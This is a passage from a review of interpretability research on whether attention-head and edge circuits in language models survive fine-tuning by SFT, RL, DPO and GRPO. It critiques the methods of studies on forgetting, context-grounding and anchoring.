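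Rojas Nunez and colleagues also tested whether training changed the most important heads most. They measured a head's importance by how much the answer's log-probability fell when they disrupted the head, and compared this with the change in its mask value. The two were almost uncorrelated, at −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 for reinforcement learning. However, they used the signed change, so if some important heads had joined the circuit and others had left it, the changes would have cancelled out. The absolute change would be a better measure of whether training spared important heads.

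Even if reinforcement learning clearly retained circuits better, that would not explain why it causes less forgetting. The researchers searched for circuits on chemistry questions, which are close to the new task, and not on the older skills that the model might forget. To link circuit retention to forgetting, they would need to find circuits for those skills and test whether damage to the circuits predicts loss of the skills.

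Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, studied edges instead of heads. They compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after a further stage of training, using maths problems that both versions of a model solved. Reinforcement learning generally raised the average estimated effect of an edge. On college maths with the longest excerpts, this average rose by 16% in Mistral and 2% in DeepSeek-Math, but fell by 5% in a Qwen2.5 model trained with DPO.

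Each method was used on a different model, so the contrast with DPO could be due to the models rather than the methods. Zhang and colleagues also averaged over all edges between whole attention layers and MLPs. That average could be the same whether a model kept its important edges or replaced them all, so the result shows how strongly edges are used but not which ones persist.

### The same heads with different behaviour

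Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, show that one can infer little about behaviour from a stable list of heads. They studied what a model does when a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorized. From one instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they trained five models with GRPO, three with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. In six of these nine models, they searched for the eight most important of the 336 heads. Each list contained seven or eight of the starting model's top eight. Two random lists would share about 0.2 heads on average, and the list for a factual recall task shared none.

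On the kind of questions used in training, DPO raised the share of conflicts in which the model followed the prompt from 58.6% to 96.4%, counting only conflicts it resolved one way or the other. On a separate test, the gain was 9.2 percentage points with DPO and 0.6 with the basic version of GRPO, averaged over four runs each. Yet head overlap was almost the same, with the GRPO model keeping all eight heads and the DPO model keeping seven.

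The DPO model seems to differ from the starting model in how strongly it uses what was already there. Gupta and Gupta estimated a direction in the starting model's activations that separates following the prompt from following memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model removed most of its gain, but the model also more often gave neither the prompt's answer nor the memorized one.

Gupta and Gupta started with an assistant, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues did, so neither study tests whether a circuit survives the step from base model to assistant. The cue experiments do test that step, and they too show that models with the same origin can behave differently. Tulu-3-8B and Meta's assistant come from the same Llama base model, but a cue raises the probability of the wrong option by about 0.15 less in Meta's assistant.

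Most of the evidence for reuse, including the entity-tracking results, concerns heads and neurons. Edges look less stable, both in the arithmetic study and in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning left the important edges in broadly the same layers but changed which ones mattered most, so small circuits transferred less reliably between the two versions.

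Within each model, by contrast, the circuits for low and high numbers transferred well to each other, so the weaker transfer between versions is less likely to be only noise from the search. As in the arithmetic study, though, a change in which edges rank highest does not necessarily mean that training rewired the circuit.
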